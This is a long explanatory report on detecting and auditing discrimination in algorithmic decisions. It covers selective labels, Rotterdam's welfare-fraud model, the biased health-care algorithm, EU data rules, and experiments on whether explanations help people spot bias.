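Many reviewers see only some of the decisions. Suppose 1,000 of the office's 10,000 applications come from group B and the rest from group A, and the approval rates are again 60% for A and 50% for B. The office refuses 3,600 people from A and 500 from B. An appeal officer who read every refusal would find that 88% of them concerned group A, and might conclude that B was treated fairly. Hsee and Li (2022), in *A framing effect in the judgment of discrimination*, found that people judge the same set of decisions differently depending on whether they see the accepted or the rejected candidates. People expect the groups to be equally represented in whichever list they see, and overlook what they could infer about the other list.

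An appeal officer does not see every refusal either. If 10% of the people refused in group A appeal, but only 4% of those refused in group B do because fewer of them have someone to help, the office receives 360 appeals from A and 20 from B. Group B, which the office treats worse, makes up a tenth of the applicants but only about a twentieth of the appeals.

The office also rarely finds out about its mistakes. A later check may reveal that it approved a family that was not entitled, but it usually hears nothing more from an entitled family it refused. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the true answer is available only for people who received a particular decision. Banks have the same problem, since they learn whether someone repays a loan only if they grant it.

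Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that equal results among accepted people do not guarantee equal results overall. If an office compares how often it approves entitled people from each group, but looks only at people it approved, it will always find a gap of zero. In the table of error rates, 525 approved applicants from A and 375 from B were entitled, so the approval rate among them is 100% for both groups. Both rates would still be 100% if the office had turned away every other entitled person from B. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that accuracy figures based on observed outcomes can mislead regulators in the same way, for instance if many defendants whom judges kept in jail would never have reoffended.

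Calculating selection rates does not require outcome data, because the office knows whom it approved. The rates are an easy way to spot a gap, but they cannot show whether it is justified. Finding out requires either rechecking some refusals or estimating the missing outcomes. Jung and colleagues had to estimate them, because officers find weapons only on people they frisk. The gap between races stayed large even when the researchers allowed their risk estimates to be off by half the average rate at which frisks turned up a weapon.

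### Are algorithms easier to inspect than people?

A computer can compare thousands of decisions far more easily than a person can, so an organisation that uses an algorithm might be easier to check than one that does not. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) makes the best-known case for this. They accept that nobody can tell what a complex model will do by reading its code, but argue that investigators do not need to read it.

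The argument starts from how hard it is to investigate people. A manager accused of favouring men may lie, or may honestly not know why she chose as she did. Nobody can rely on her to say whether she would have hired the same applicant if he had been a woman. Statistics may not help either. If a firm has hired ten people in five years and 20 qualifications might be relevant, there are too few similar candidates to compare.

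An algorithm leaves evidence that an investigator can examine. Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish the "trainer", which learns from past cases, from the "screener", the finished model that scores applicants. People decide which outcome the trainer should predict, which inputs it may use and which past cases it learns from. The screener follows largely mechanically from those choices. An investigator with access to the choices, the training data and the screener can score any applicant, change one fact and score them again. She can also retrain the model to predict something else and see how much of the gap between groups disappears. If a supplier has secretly marked down one group by hand, retraining on the same data should produce a more accurate model and expose the change.

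One member of the team has studied discrimination by both people and an algorithm. In a 2004 study, he and a colleague sent employers fictitious résumés and found that applicants with typically White names got 50% more calls for interview than those with typically Black names. In *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (Mullainathan, 2019), he recalls that after months of faxing résumés and setting up telephone numbers, the researchers still could not say that any one firm was at fault. He later studied an algorithm that chose patients for extra medical help. The researchers could in effect test it on hundreds of thousands of patients, and found that it rated Black patients as lower-risk than equally sick White ones because it measured sickness by health care spending, and American society spends less on Black patients. Correcting this would more than double the number of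 Black patients who got extra help, and the manufacturer built a prototype with the correction.

The reviewer above needs 39 working days to collect 770 decisions, while an investigator with the model and last year's files could score all 10,000 files in less than a day. But Kleinberg and colleagues say the organisation must store the goal, inputs, training data and model, and open them to examination. Without these safeguards, they warn, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now. Mullainathan wrote in 2019 that the necessary regulation did not exist. Axios' *A tug-of-war over biased AI* (2019) reported plenty of resistance to his optimism, including from people who think AI has no place in some high-stakes decisions.

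Seven years later, European regulators can demand the training data, but caseworkers cannot, and the plaintiffs in the Workday case could not get the company's bias tests. Kleinberg and colleagues foresaw part of this, noting that public agencies often buy algorithms from firms that want to keep the details secret. They also noted that systems that learn continuously, such as those that place online advertisements, may not store enough information to reconstruct what they did.

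With complete access to the model, an investigator doesn't have to wait for decisions to arrive, but she still has to find out whether they are correct. The audit of the health algorithm succeeded because the researchers could compare the spending it predicted with records of how sick the patients were. The benefits office has only its caseworkers' old decisions to compare with, so the investigator would have to recheck what people were really entitled to. If she needs 385 entitled applicants from each of two groups and each recheck takes an hour, those rechecks would take 770 hours, or about 96 working days, and she would need more time for the files that turn out not to qualify.

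Testing the model also doesn't cover what people do with its scores. If caseworkers overlook high scores for applicants who remind them of themselves, the office's decisions can favour one group even when the model passes every test. Kleinberg and colleagues reply that the records will at least show exactly where people departed from the algorithm. This helps considerably, although the reasons for each departure are as hard to establish as before.

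The verdict of a fairness test can also be unstable. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) ran identical models under different numerical settings, such as the precision of the arithmetic, and checked whether each passed a fairness test with a limit of 0.05. The verdict changed in 6 of the 17 cases where the sample was too small to show which side of the limit the true value lay on, and in none of the other 43. A supplier's model that is close to the limit could therefore pass or fail depending on these settings.

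Wachter and colleagues raise the most serious difficulty, which is who would start an investigation. People who discriminate often give themselves away through a remark, a tone of voice or an obvious preference, and European discrimination law has relied on victims to notice. A family refused by a model gets the same letter as everyone else and may never suspect that its group fares worse. An algorithm can therefore be easier than a person for an investigator with full access to examine, but harder for its victims to suspect. The Uber case began with drivers who knew that they had lost their accounts and could find one another through an association. Refused families rarely have either advantage, so being able to inspect the model will do little for them unless somebody routinely compares results across groups, without waiting for a complaint.

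## What people learn from seeing the training data

A caseworker has no right to see the past files used to train her office's model, but the office could decide to show her. How much that would help depends on what it shows her, since "access to the training data" can mean anything from a paragraph describing the files to the files themselves.

### Four kinds of access

At a minimum, an office can describe the training data, for example as "50,000 applications from the past five years, each labelled with the caseworker's decision". A careful reader can work out from this that the model was trained to imitate caseworkers, whether or not they applied the law correctly. However, she has to trust that the description is accurate.

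Summary statistics describe one column of the data at a time. They might show that 10% of the files have a gap in the payslips and that 30% ended in a refusal. They are good at showing who is missing. If a tenth of today's applicants rent a room in a shared flat and hardly any past ones did, the model has had little chance to learn about them. But summary statistics don't show how columns are related, so nobody could tell from the first two figures that caseworkers refused 60% of applicants with a gap and only about 27% of the others.

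The training data has one row for each past application, and an analyst can see from the rows which facts occur together. She can also run them through the model to see which applicants it scores highly. But if the rows do not record who belongs to a group, she cannot tell whether the model treats that group worse.

Suppose the office also gives her the decision on each file and a column marking the 5,000 of the 50,000 applicants who had been seriously ill. She finds a gap in the payslips of 2,000 of them (40%), but of only 3,000 of the other 45,000 (7%). Among people with a gap, caseworkers refused ill applicants and others at the same rate, and likewise among people without one. Yet overall they refused 2,000 of the ill applicants (40%) and 13,000 of the others (29%). A model trained on these decisions will reproduce most of that difference without using illness as an input. She cannot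 tell how many of the 2,000 ill applicants who were refused were entitled to support, because the label records only what the caseworker decided.

### What most people miss

Few people who look at training data find a flaw of this kind, even a far more blatant one. Chen, Jang and Sundar (2025) ran three online experiments with 769 people in total for *Racial Bias in AI Training Data*. They built a prototype that was supposed to recognise emotions in photographs of faces, and asked participants to assess its training images.

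In the first experiment, the happy faces were mostly White and the sad ones mostly Black. A model trained on such images can classify most of them correctly by skin colour alone. Test images held back from the same collection would show the same pattern, so the problem becomes obvious only when someone tests the model on happy Black faces and sad White ones.

The second experiment left a group out, for example by showing only White faces, both happy and sad. The third had equal numbers of Black and White participants and compared five sets of images: happy White and sad Black faces, the reverse, only White faces, only Black faces, and a set in which race and emotion were unrelated.

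Most participants noticed no bias in any of the three experiments, according to *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*, a summary from Penn State, where two of the researchers work. Most began to suspect bias only when they saw the system misread Black faces and classify White ones correctly. Black participants were more likely than White ones to see a problem, but often only when the unhappy faces were Black. A benefits office might therefore catch more bias by asking people from the affected groups to look at its data, though they could still miss some.

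The researchers asked whether the system treated every racial group equally. Someone could have noticed that the happy faces were White and still answered yes, because she did not realise the system would learn from that pattern. A clearer display would help people who missed the pattern, but people who saw it and thought it harmless would first need to understand how a model learns. The participants were members of the public judging photographs. A caseworker knows her applicants better, but her task is harder, because skin colour is visible in a photograph, whereas a payslip does not show that the applicant was in hospital.

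Seeing training data can also reassure people more than it should. Penn State's *Transparent labeling of training data may boost trust in artificial intelligence* describes an earlier experiment in which 430 people tried a similar prototype. Those who saw images with accurate emotion labels trusted the system more than those who saw a set with half of the labels wrong. Accurate labels justify some trust, but they do not show that a system works equally well for everyone. Some participants also saw the system classify every White face correctly and every Black face wrongly. Their trust fell, but they felt no less attached to the system and no less inclined to use it again.

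Small cues may be enough to reassure people. *Communicating and combating algorithmic bias* (2024), an experiment with 597 people, found that cues suggesting racial diversity in the training data or among the people who labelled it raised participants' trust and expectations of fairness. An office that put "based on a diverse set of applications" beside each score might make its caseworkers less watchful.

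People seem to reason better about training data when someone else has already counted it. Tong and colleagues asked participants to rate imaginary cancer-detection systems, and varied how much training data the system had for each of two racial groups. Either both groups had the same amount, or one had three or 20 times as much. In one example, a model trained only on Race A was 88% accurate, a model trained only on Race B was 78% accurate, and there was three times as much data for Race A. Participants rated the fairness of three final systems: one that was 88% accurate for both groups, one that was 83% accurate for both, and one that kept the 10-point gap.

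When the group with more data also had the higher accuracy, as in this example, participants showed no clear preference among the three systems. When the group with more data had the lower accuracy, they rated keeping the gap significantly fairer in three of four comparisons. A shortage of data could explain why a system does worse for the group with less data, and collecting more might fix it. But a shortage cannot explain lower accuracy for the group with more data, so participants seem to have concluded that cancer was harder to detect in that group.

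This evidence is limited, because 85 of the 380 people who began the survey passed the researchers' checks, and 52 of those 85 rated their knowledge of machine learning above the middle of the scale. Tong and colleagues also told their participants about the imbalance, while the participants who looked at faces had to find it themselves. An office with little time to train its staff would probably do better to tell them in a sentence who is missing from the files than to give them the files.

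### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

Trained investigators can learn far more from training data, as journalists showed with a welfare model in Rotterdam. From 2017 to 2021 the Dutch city used the model, built with the consultancy Accenture, to help choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, has published a detailed account of how it analyzed the model.

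The model used 315 inputs, including age, sex, neighbourhood, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance, and produced a score between 0 and 1. The city ranked everyone by score and investigated people from the top tenth, typically 1,000 to 1,500 a year. Some only had to hand in documents such as bank statements. Investigators visited others at home and reportedly counted toothbrushes, presumably to check whether a partner lived there.

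Lighthouse sent freedom of information requests to governments across Europe. Of the dozens of cities it contacted, only Rotterdam handed over its model, along with the source code and internal evaluations. Rotterdam refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and instead sent a file of charts showing how the values of each input were distributed. When the journalists looked at the code behind the charts, they found the actual rows of training data, without names, phone numbers or postcodes. The city said this should not have happened. After consulting privacy experts and lawyers, the journalists decided to use the rows and delete them after publication.

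The data's rows, about 12,700 in all, described people the city had already investigated. The city had labelled each person "fraud" or "no fraud", and "fraud" included honest mistakes. It had picked some of these people at random and others because of an anonymous tip, because an earlier version of the model had ranked them highly, or because it was checking a whole category of people, such as young men in one neighbourhood.

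A model trained on such cases can treat a difference in how the city found people as a difference in how they behaved. Suppose 21% of men and 21% of women have broken a rule. If the city investigates men at random, it finds about 21 rule-breakers in every 100. If it investigates women mainly on tips, and half the tips are right, it finds about 50 in every 100, and the model learns that women are more than twice as likely to break the rules. Lighthouse gives a similar example, though it does not know which groups this affected in Rotterdam. It does know that about half of the people in the training data had broken a rule, compared with about 21% of those the city picked at random.

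A chart of ages alone would have revealed another weakness. The training data included only 52 people under 27. A representative set of the same size would have included about 880, because people under 27 make up about 7% of Rotterdam's welfare recipients. Yet age was by far the most important input, and the younger people were, the higher they scored. The scores of people under 27 were therefore based on very few cases and on whatever the model extrapolated from older people.

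To find out which traits raised the score, the journalists made copies of the rows that differed in only one trait. They ran one copy through the model with everyone as a man and another with everyone as a woman, so any difference in the scores had to come from sex alone. They also compared the groups in the unaltered data. They counted people as flagged if they scored above the cutoff for the top tenth of the training data.

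| Comparison | Groups as they stood in the data | Same people with only this trait changed |
|---|---|---|
| People who had not passed the Dutch-language requirement, against those who had | Almost twice as likely to be flagged | More than 1.5 times as likely |
| Parents, against their expected share of flagged people | Almost 1.7 times | 1.09 times, for parents of one child |
| Women, against men | Average score 0.01 higher | Average score almost 0.02 higher |

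The figures for parents show why the journalists needed both comparisons. Parenthood itself made little difference, but things that often go with it, such as having been in a relationship, raised the score. An official who changed only the parenthood input would have concluded that the model treated parents much like everyone else.

The effects of individual inputs also added up. About 20 inputs concerned language, and when the journalists set them all to poor Dutch for everyone, the model flagged 2.22 times as many people as when they set them all to good Dutch. The model was more than five times as likely to flag someone with the traits of a migrant mother as someone with those of a single Dutch man.

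The city could have found much of this itself. Its code included a script that checked whether people of a particular sex, age, district or relationship status were over-represented in the top tenth. The handbook for its data scientists did not mention the script, and the city confirmed that nobody had used it. The city says that similar internal checks uncovered bias, and that it changed the inputs four times before it withdrew the model.

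The rows did not include the labels, which the city also refused to release because of privacy, so the journalists could not measure error rates. They could show that the model flagged women more often than men, but not whether the women it flagged had broken the rules as often as the men it flagged. To answer that fairly, they would have needed the labels of people the city had picked at random, and they did not know which rows those were. Recipients must report changes in their household or finances. If young parents go through more such changes and forget to report some of them, the model was partly accurate in flagging young parents more often.

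Two criticisms hold despite this limit. The first is that the model performed poorly. The city's own evaluation found it only 50% more accurate than choosing people at random. If checking 100 people at random finds 21 rule-breakers, checking 100 people chosen by the model would find roughly 32, and the other 68 would be investigated needlessly. The second is that some inputs may be unfair to use even if they make the model more accurate. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which advises the Dutch government, considers it indirect discrimination by origin to treat people as high-risk because of their language.

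Comparing the city's published description of the model with what the journalists found shows how far such a description can mislead. *Re-examining benefit recipients*, the city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, states that the algorithm did not process information that could lead directly to discrimination, "such as nationality, age or health status". In the version that Lighthouse examined, age was the most important input. The entry may refer to another version, since the city changed the inputs several times, but nobody who had only the description could have known to ask. The entry does disclose that the city gave up on an improved model because it could not rule out that inputs such as language skills were related to nationality or origin.

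Outsiders seldom see an algorithm's training data. Feathers reports in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that the public got a full picture of Rotterdam's model only six years after the city began using it. In the United States, some agencies gave a privacy group copies of contracts that required a fraud-detection supplier to test its product, but withheld the test results as confidential. Ten years after Michigan introduced an automated system that wrongly denied unemployment benefits to tens of thousands of people, a lawyer who represented some of them still did not know whether he had seen its actual algorithm. City officials can have much better access, as they did with Amsterdam's fraud model, Smart Check.

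### When the label is the wrong one

Rotterdam's labels were unreliable because of how the city had chosen whom to investigate. Labels can also measure the wrong thing even when they are all accurate. The best-known example is the American health algorithm that Mullainathan considered easier to fix than biased people.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm gave each patient a risk score. The health system automatically selected patients in the top 3% for a programme of extra care, and it asked doctors to consider anyone else above the 55th percentile.

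The algorithm gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick White patients, but it looked fair by common standards. Its developers had left race out of the inputs, and it predicted its label, the cost of a patient's care in the following year, about equally well for both groups. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, care went on to cost $35,541 on average for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Possible reasons include difficulty in getting to a doctor, distrust of the health system and doctors' perceptions of Black patients. As a result, at the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. If the algorithm had ranked equally sick patients equally, the share of patients above the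 threshold who were Black would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Reading the training data would not have exposed the problem, since every row gave a true cost. A one-line description of the data might have exposed it, if somebody had read that the label was total medical spending and asked whether spending measures need. To prove that spending did not measure need, the researchers had to link the scores to patients' diagnoses and laboratory results.

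They then trained three models on the same inputs with different labels. When the model predicted total cost, 14.1% of the patients in the highest-risk group were Black. The figure was 21.0% when it predicted avoidable costs, such as emergency visits, and 26.7% when it predicted flare-ups of chronic illness. The models differed much less in how well they predicted costs and illness. Doctors had corrected very little of the disparity. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, barely more than the 18.3% expected if doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

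The manufacturer repeated the analysis on almost 3.7 million patients and got the same result. Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. With a label that combined cost and health, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. Two senators wrote to the heads of large insurance companies about the findings. Yet more than four years later, in *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, Obermeyer (2024) told a Senate committee that many of the biased algorithms were still in use.

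In the same testimony he argued that buyers and regulators do not need to see the training data. They can require developers to state what an algorithm predicts, then check its predictions against that target on independent data, both overall and within each protected group. This protects trade secrets and detects inaccurate predictions whatever their cause. It also helps buyers see when an algorithm sold as a measure of health needs actually predicts costs.

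This goes against the emphasis of the earlier paper, in which Obermeyer and his colleagues wrote that outsiders without the training data, the label and the method can only guess why a disparity arises. Both positions can hold because a hospital deciding whether to buy an algorithm can manage with a test of its predictions, but a developer repairing it must know what went wrong. The test also needs an independent measure of the target, which the hospital had and the benefits office lacks.

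### Looking for bias with sensitive data

An analyst comparing two groups has to know who belongs to each. The American hospital had asked patients for their race. Lighthouse had no data on ethnicity, and Rotterdam refused to disclose how many of its welfare recipients had a migrant background, so the journalists used language as a stand-in.

The GDPR can make it hard for a European benefits office to check whether its model refuses too many people from a minority, or too many who have been ill. It generally prohibits the use of "special categories" of data, which include health, ethnicity and religion but not sex or age, unless an exception applies. There is good reason for this, since someone who obtained a list of welfare recipients by ethnicity could do serious harm with it, and records can leak. Rotterdam accidentally released 12,700 people's records in a file of charts.

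The AI Act tries to reconcile the two aims. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to check their data for bias, and it originally let them use special categories of data for this purpose in exceptional cases. It did not give deployers the same permission, although an office using a system can introduce a bias that the supplier never sees, for instance by changing the threshold for refusals.

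The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced that permission with a broader one in a new Article 4a. The new permission covers deployers as well as providers, and other AI systems and models as well as high-risk ones. One of the regulation's stated reasons is that biased tools for assessing applications for public permits or licences can shut some groups out of public services. The Omnibus is already in force, so providers can use sensitive data to prepare for their duties under Article 10 before those duties begin.

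The permission comes with six conditions. An organisation may use the sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough to detect and correct the bias. It must limit their re-use and protect them with measures such as pseudonyms. It must control and document who has access. It may not pass them to other parties. It must delete them once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if their retention period runs out. It must also record why it needed them. In addition, the use must be "strictly necessary", a test that the EU's data protection authorities had asked lawmakers to keep, as the National Law Review reported after their joint opinion of January 2026.

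These conditions make misuse less likely, but they also make the results harder to check. Read literally, the ban on sharing the data would prevent an office from using this permission to give an outside researcher its ethnicity column, so nobody outside could repeat its test. An office that deletes the column after correcting a bias would also have to collect the information again to find out whether the bias had returned.

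A larger weakness is that the new permission places no duty on most organisations to look for bias. Article 4a expressly imposes none on deployers, or on providers of systems that are not high-risk. The benefits office may now check whether its model is unfair to people who have been ill, but this article does not require it to.

### Language models

An office that uses a general-purpose language model, of the kind behind chatbots, can learn much less from the training data. The developer trained the model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, and the office then instructs it in ordinary language to assess an application. Because the developer did not train it on past applications labelled with decisions, an analyst has no refusals to count and no label like "cost" or "refused" to question. Even if she could search all the text, she could hardly work out how the model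 would treat a gap in someone's payslips.

People outside the companies often cannot search the training data, because developers disclose little about it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that companies' average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and that training data was among the things they were most secretive about. The comparison between the two years is rough because, according to the index's own page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers made several of the 100 indicators stricter and scored some of the 13 companies for the first time.

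The EU's AI Act requires providers that have placed a new general-purpose model on the EU market since 2 August 2025 to publish a summary of its training content. According to *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), the summary must appear where people can reasonably be expected to find it, in practice alongside the model. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses this duty as one of the Act's copyright obligations. A novelist might learn from such a summary whether a developer is likely to have used her books, but a caseworker would learn almost nothing about how the model will judge her applicants.

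The office can still inspect any data it adds to the model. If it trains the model further on its own 50,000 files, an analyst can examine them in the ways described above. If it includes ten past decisions as examples in the model's instructions, a caseworker can read them all in an afternoon and check whether any refused people for missing payslips that nobody had requested. To find out what else the model has learned, the office has to test it, for example by submitting the same application under different names.

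## What people learn from an explanation of the result

A caseworker who never sees the training data may still see an explanation of how strongly each input affected an applicant's score. For example, her screen could show that a gap in the payslips added most to a score of 0.82 and that a long tenancy lowered it slightly. European law now entitles some applicants to an explanation as well.

An explanation of one result can expose a mistake about one person. If the screen shows three missing payslips and the payslips are in the file, the caseworker knows that the software misread them. How well this works depends on the design of the explanation. *Credit where credit is due*, a 2025 research note from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, describes an online experiment that tested whether people could tell when a credit decision rested on wrong data or faulty logic. The method of explanation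 significantly affected how well they did this, but the effect varied with the type of error.

To find unfairness to a group, people need an explanation that shows how often the model refuses each group and which inputs produce the difference. Many researchers have hoped that explanations in general would make decisions fairer. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) reviews 175 articles that make such claims and attaches many caveats to them.

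### One loan refusal

Suppose a lender adds up points and approves everyone who reaches 50. It refuses a Black woman and sends her this explanation:

| Input | Points |
|---|---|
| Starting score for everyone | 60 |
| Four years in the same job | +3 |
| Income | +4 |
| Existing debts | −6 |
| Postcode | −14 |
| Total | 47 |

The explanation is complete and correct. The model does not use race, and the lender can say that people in her postcode have repaid less often in the past, which may be true. A White neighbour with the same job, income and debts would get the same table.

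Now suppose the lender has 10,000 applicants and takes 14 points off everyone in certain postcodes, where 1,400 of its 2,000 Black applicants and 800 of its 8,000 White applicants live.

| Postcode | Black applicants | Approved | White applicants | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked down | 1,400 | 560 (40%) | 800 | 320 (40%) |
| Not marked down | 600 | 420 (70%) | 7,200 | 5,040 (70%) |
| All | 2,000 | 980 (49%) | 8,000 | 5,360 (67%) |

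The approval rate for Black applicants is 73% of the rate for White applicants, which fails the four-fifths rule of thumb. If the lender ignored postcodes and approved 70% of people everywhere, the gap would disappear. Postcode is acting as a proxy for race, but nobody could learn this from the woman's explanation without knowing the racial makeup of each postcode. The lender may not know either, since lenders rarely record race and usually have to estimate it, often from surnames and addresses (Sharma, 2026, *Now You See Me Now You Don't*).

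Sharma, who works for the American lender Upstart, proposes finding such proxies by measuring how much more common a value is inside a group than outside it. Here 70% of Black applicants and 10% of White ones live in a marked-down postcode, so the ratio is seven. The test looks for the most revealing value of each input, because an input can reveal little about most people but a lot about a few.

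Using a ratio also keeps the test equally strict for small groups. Suppose a lender instead flagged an input only if at least 95% of the people with a particular value belonged to the group. The value would have to be at least 19 times as common inside the group as outside it if the group made up half of the applicants, and about 614 times as common if it made up 3%. Sharma leaves it to each lender to decide which ratio is too high. The ratio also doesn't indicate whether the lender has a good reason to use the input. Credit scores, for example, differ between groups, but lenders generally treat them as acceptable.

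An explanation can also single out a group without naming it. In *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, Sonna and Grastien (2025) discuss a male applicant whom a model rated a good credit risk. The explanation listed a minimal set of facts that guaranteed this result, including that he was single and wanted to buy a car. In the German dataset they used, no single woman had applied for a car loan, so the explanation could fit only men. They also prove that, where a proxy exists, two models can make the same decision for every real person although only one of them uses gender. Checking whether an explanation mentions gender therefore cannot settle whether women are treated worse.

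*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) raises a related objection, that ordinary explanations do not distinguish proxies from legitimate qualifications. It describes an audit that measures how many points an application gains or loses because of protected characteristics. The sum of these shifts over all applications reproduces the gap between groups. In the loan example, an auditor who changed only the woman's race would find no shift, because race is not one of the model's inputs. The auditor would also have to change her postcode, and would need to know which postcodes to compare.

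### When the chart shows gender, and when it shows a college

In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) tested whether people notice a proxy for gender. They asked 350 people to predict whether borrowers in real loans from the American lending site Prosper would repay on time. The researchers assigned each borrower a gender so that 40% of the women and 60% of the men had repaid on time, then trained a model on this data. Some participants saw each borrower's gender, while others saw a university instead, which was sometimes a women's college.

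Each participant judged ten borrowers with the model's prediction shown alongside. The model predicted that two of the five women and three of the five men would repay. Some participants also saw a bar chart of how far each input had pushed the prediction towards "complete" or "late". The researchers then told everyone that the model had failed the four-fifths test, and told some of those who saw borrowers' universities which ones were mostly for women. After that, everyone judged ten more borrowers.

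The table shows how these changes affected two measures. One is how fair participants thought the model was, on a five-point scale. The other is the approval ratio, which is the share of women a participant approved divided by the share of men. Asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

| Change | Gender visible: fairness rating | Gender visible: approval ratio | University visible: fairness rating | University visible: approval ratio |
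|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chart added | −0.89* | −0.13* | +0.11 | −0.10* |
| Told of the bias, no chart | −0.29 | +0.09 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Told of the bias, with chart | −0.01 | +0.09 | −0.43* | +0.10* |
| Told of the bias and the women's colleges, no chart | – | – | −0.42* | +0.06 |
| Told of the bias and the women's colleges, with chart | – | – | −0.66* | +0.16* |

The chart helped people notice the bias when it showed gender. When it showed a university instead, people who saw the chart judged the model to be about as fair as people who did not see it did. Yet both versions of the chart made decisions less equal. Participants who saw the chart approved 13 percentage points fewer women when it showed gender and 7 points fewer when it showed the university.

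The participants' comments suggest that this happened because the chart gave them a reason to agree with the model. One, judging a borrower from a women's college, wrote that the applicant "didn't go to a good college". Another wrote, even after hearing about the bias, that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

Telling people about the bias and the women's colleges made those who saw charts fairer, but mostly by undoing the harm the charts had done. Their approval ratio ended up about the same as that of people who saw no chart and were not told about the bias.

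The charts did raise accuracy, by about four points when gender was visible and about two when the university was visible. But the researchers had set up a task in which women were less likely to repay, so approving fewer women improved accuracy. A lender that judged explanations only by accuracy would have kept the charts, although American law forbids lenders to consider gender even if it predicts repayment.

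The participants were members of the public, who judged only five women in each round. Experienced staff may use explanations differently, and the 1,411 professionals in an EU experiment on overruling algorithms also saw some explanations. Noticing gender in an explanation does not always improve decisions. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer (2022) concludes that such explanations are not a reliable way to make outcomes fairer. Participants in that study overrode the algorithm 4.5 percentage points more often when the explanation highlighted gender, but these overrides were no more accurate than others, according to Gallaga's University of Texas summary, *When Should Humans Override AI?*

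### Clear charts and crowded ones

The design of a chart can affect whether people notice even an obvious bias. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025), Kaufman, Endres and colleagues showed 818 people seven loan decisions by a model that approved 24% of men and 1.4% of women. Sex appeared among the inputs. Different participants saw different charts, including charts from SHAP and LIME, two widely used explanation tools.

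People who understood the charts better trusted the model less. The correlation was modest (−0.28), and the researchers attributed it to bias, since participants who understood more saw more bias, and those who saw more bias trusted the model less. To test whether the link was causal, they took a chart that had left people to infer certain figures and added those figures to it. Comprehension and perceived bias rose, and trust fell. When they explained a fairer model with an easily understood chart, trust rose. The lower trust in the original model was therefore a sign that the charts had helped people see its bias.

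But the researchers could also raise trust without changing the model. They complicated one version of the chart with extra graphs that appeared when the user pointed at an input. People understood it almost as well as a simpler version, but saw less bias and trusted the model more. The effects were small, about a quarter of a standard deviation for perceived bias and a fifth for trust. Participants also trusted the model more when they thought it would give them a loan, so applicants it approves may be poor judges of its fairness.

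An explanation can also reassure people with true but irrelevant facts. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model to predict whether law graduates would pass the bar exam. It predicted that every Black man would fail and everyone else would pass. Because most people pass, predicting a pass for everybody would have been right 94.8% of the time, so the model's 93.7% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds.

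Each of 83 participants judged eight candidates with the model's predictions beside them. One group saw little more than the candidate's profile, a second also saw accuracy figures, and a third saw the accuracy figures, charts of the candidate's grades and profiles of similar candidates. All the information was accurate. The third group agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others. In the first group, 12 of 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender, and fewer did so in the other two. Nobody worked out the rule. The study is small, but it suggests that a supplier could make a discriminatory model more convincing by adding accurate information to the screen.

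### The parole experiment

Goyal and colleagues told people about the bias in a sentence or two. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, put an explanation of the model's bias across groups beside every decision. They asked 48 Americans, half Black and half White, to grant or deny parole. They took the profiles from the COMPAS data and copied each criminal record across races and sexes so that neither race nor sex would predict reoffending.

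Participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with a recommendation from an AI system, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart. The chart supposedly showed how strongly the AI was biased by race, in which direction, and which inputs contributed. No real AI was involved. The researchers balanced the recommendations so that half of those for each group were right, and chose the numbers in the charts at random.

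For each participant, the researchers calculated the gap between accuracy on Black and White candidates, ignoring which was higher. The average gap fell from 26.6 points to 16.7 with advice alone and 11.1 with advice and the chart. They concluded that the charts had made people fairer.

However, unbiased people would have shown almost the same fall. Participants were right about 60% of the time in all three conditions. An unbiased person with that accuracy who judges four Black and four White candidates might happen to get three right in one group and two in the other, which is a gap of 25 points. With 16 candidates of each race, luck largely evens out. Averaging over participants does not remove these chance gaps, because the researchers count every gap as positive.

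| Condition | Candidates of each race | Observed gap (points) | Gap expected from chance alone (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 4 | 26.6 | 26.7 |
| With AI advice | 8 | 16.7 | 19.2 |
| With AI advice and chart | 16 | 11.1 | 13.8 |

With advice, the observed gaps are slightly smaller than expected by chance, by 2.5 points without the chart and 2.7 points with it. Balanced advice may have evened out people's decisions a little, but the chart added almost nothing to that effect. The accuracy gaps between male and female candidates follow the same pattern, at 24.5, 17.2 and 11.0 points.

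*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that common measures exaggerate the differences between groups, especially when some groups are small, and offers a corrected estimate. *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* (2025) finds that small samples can exaggerate or hide disparities.

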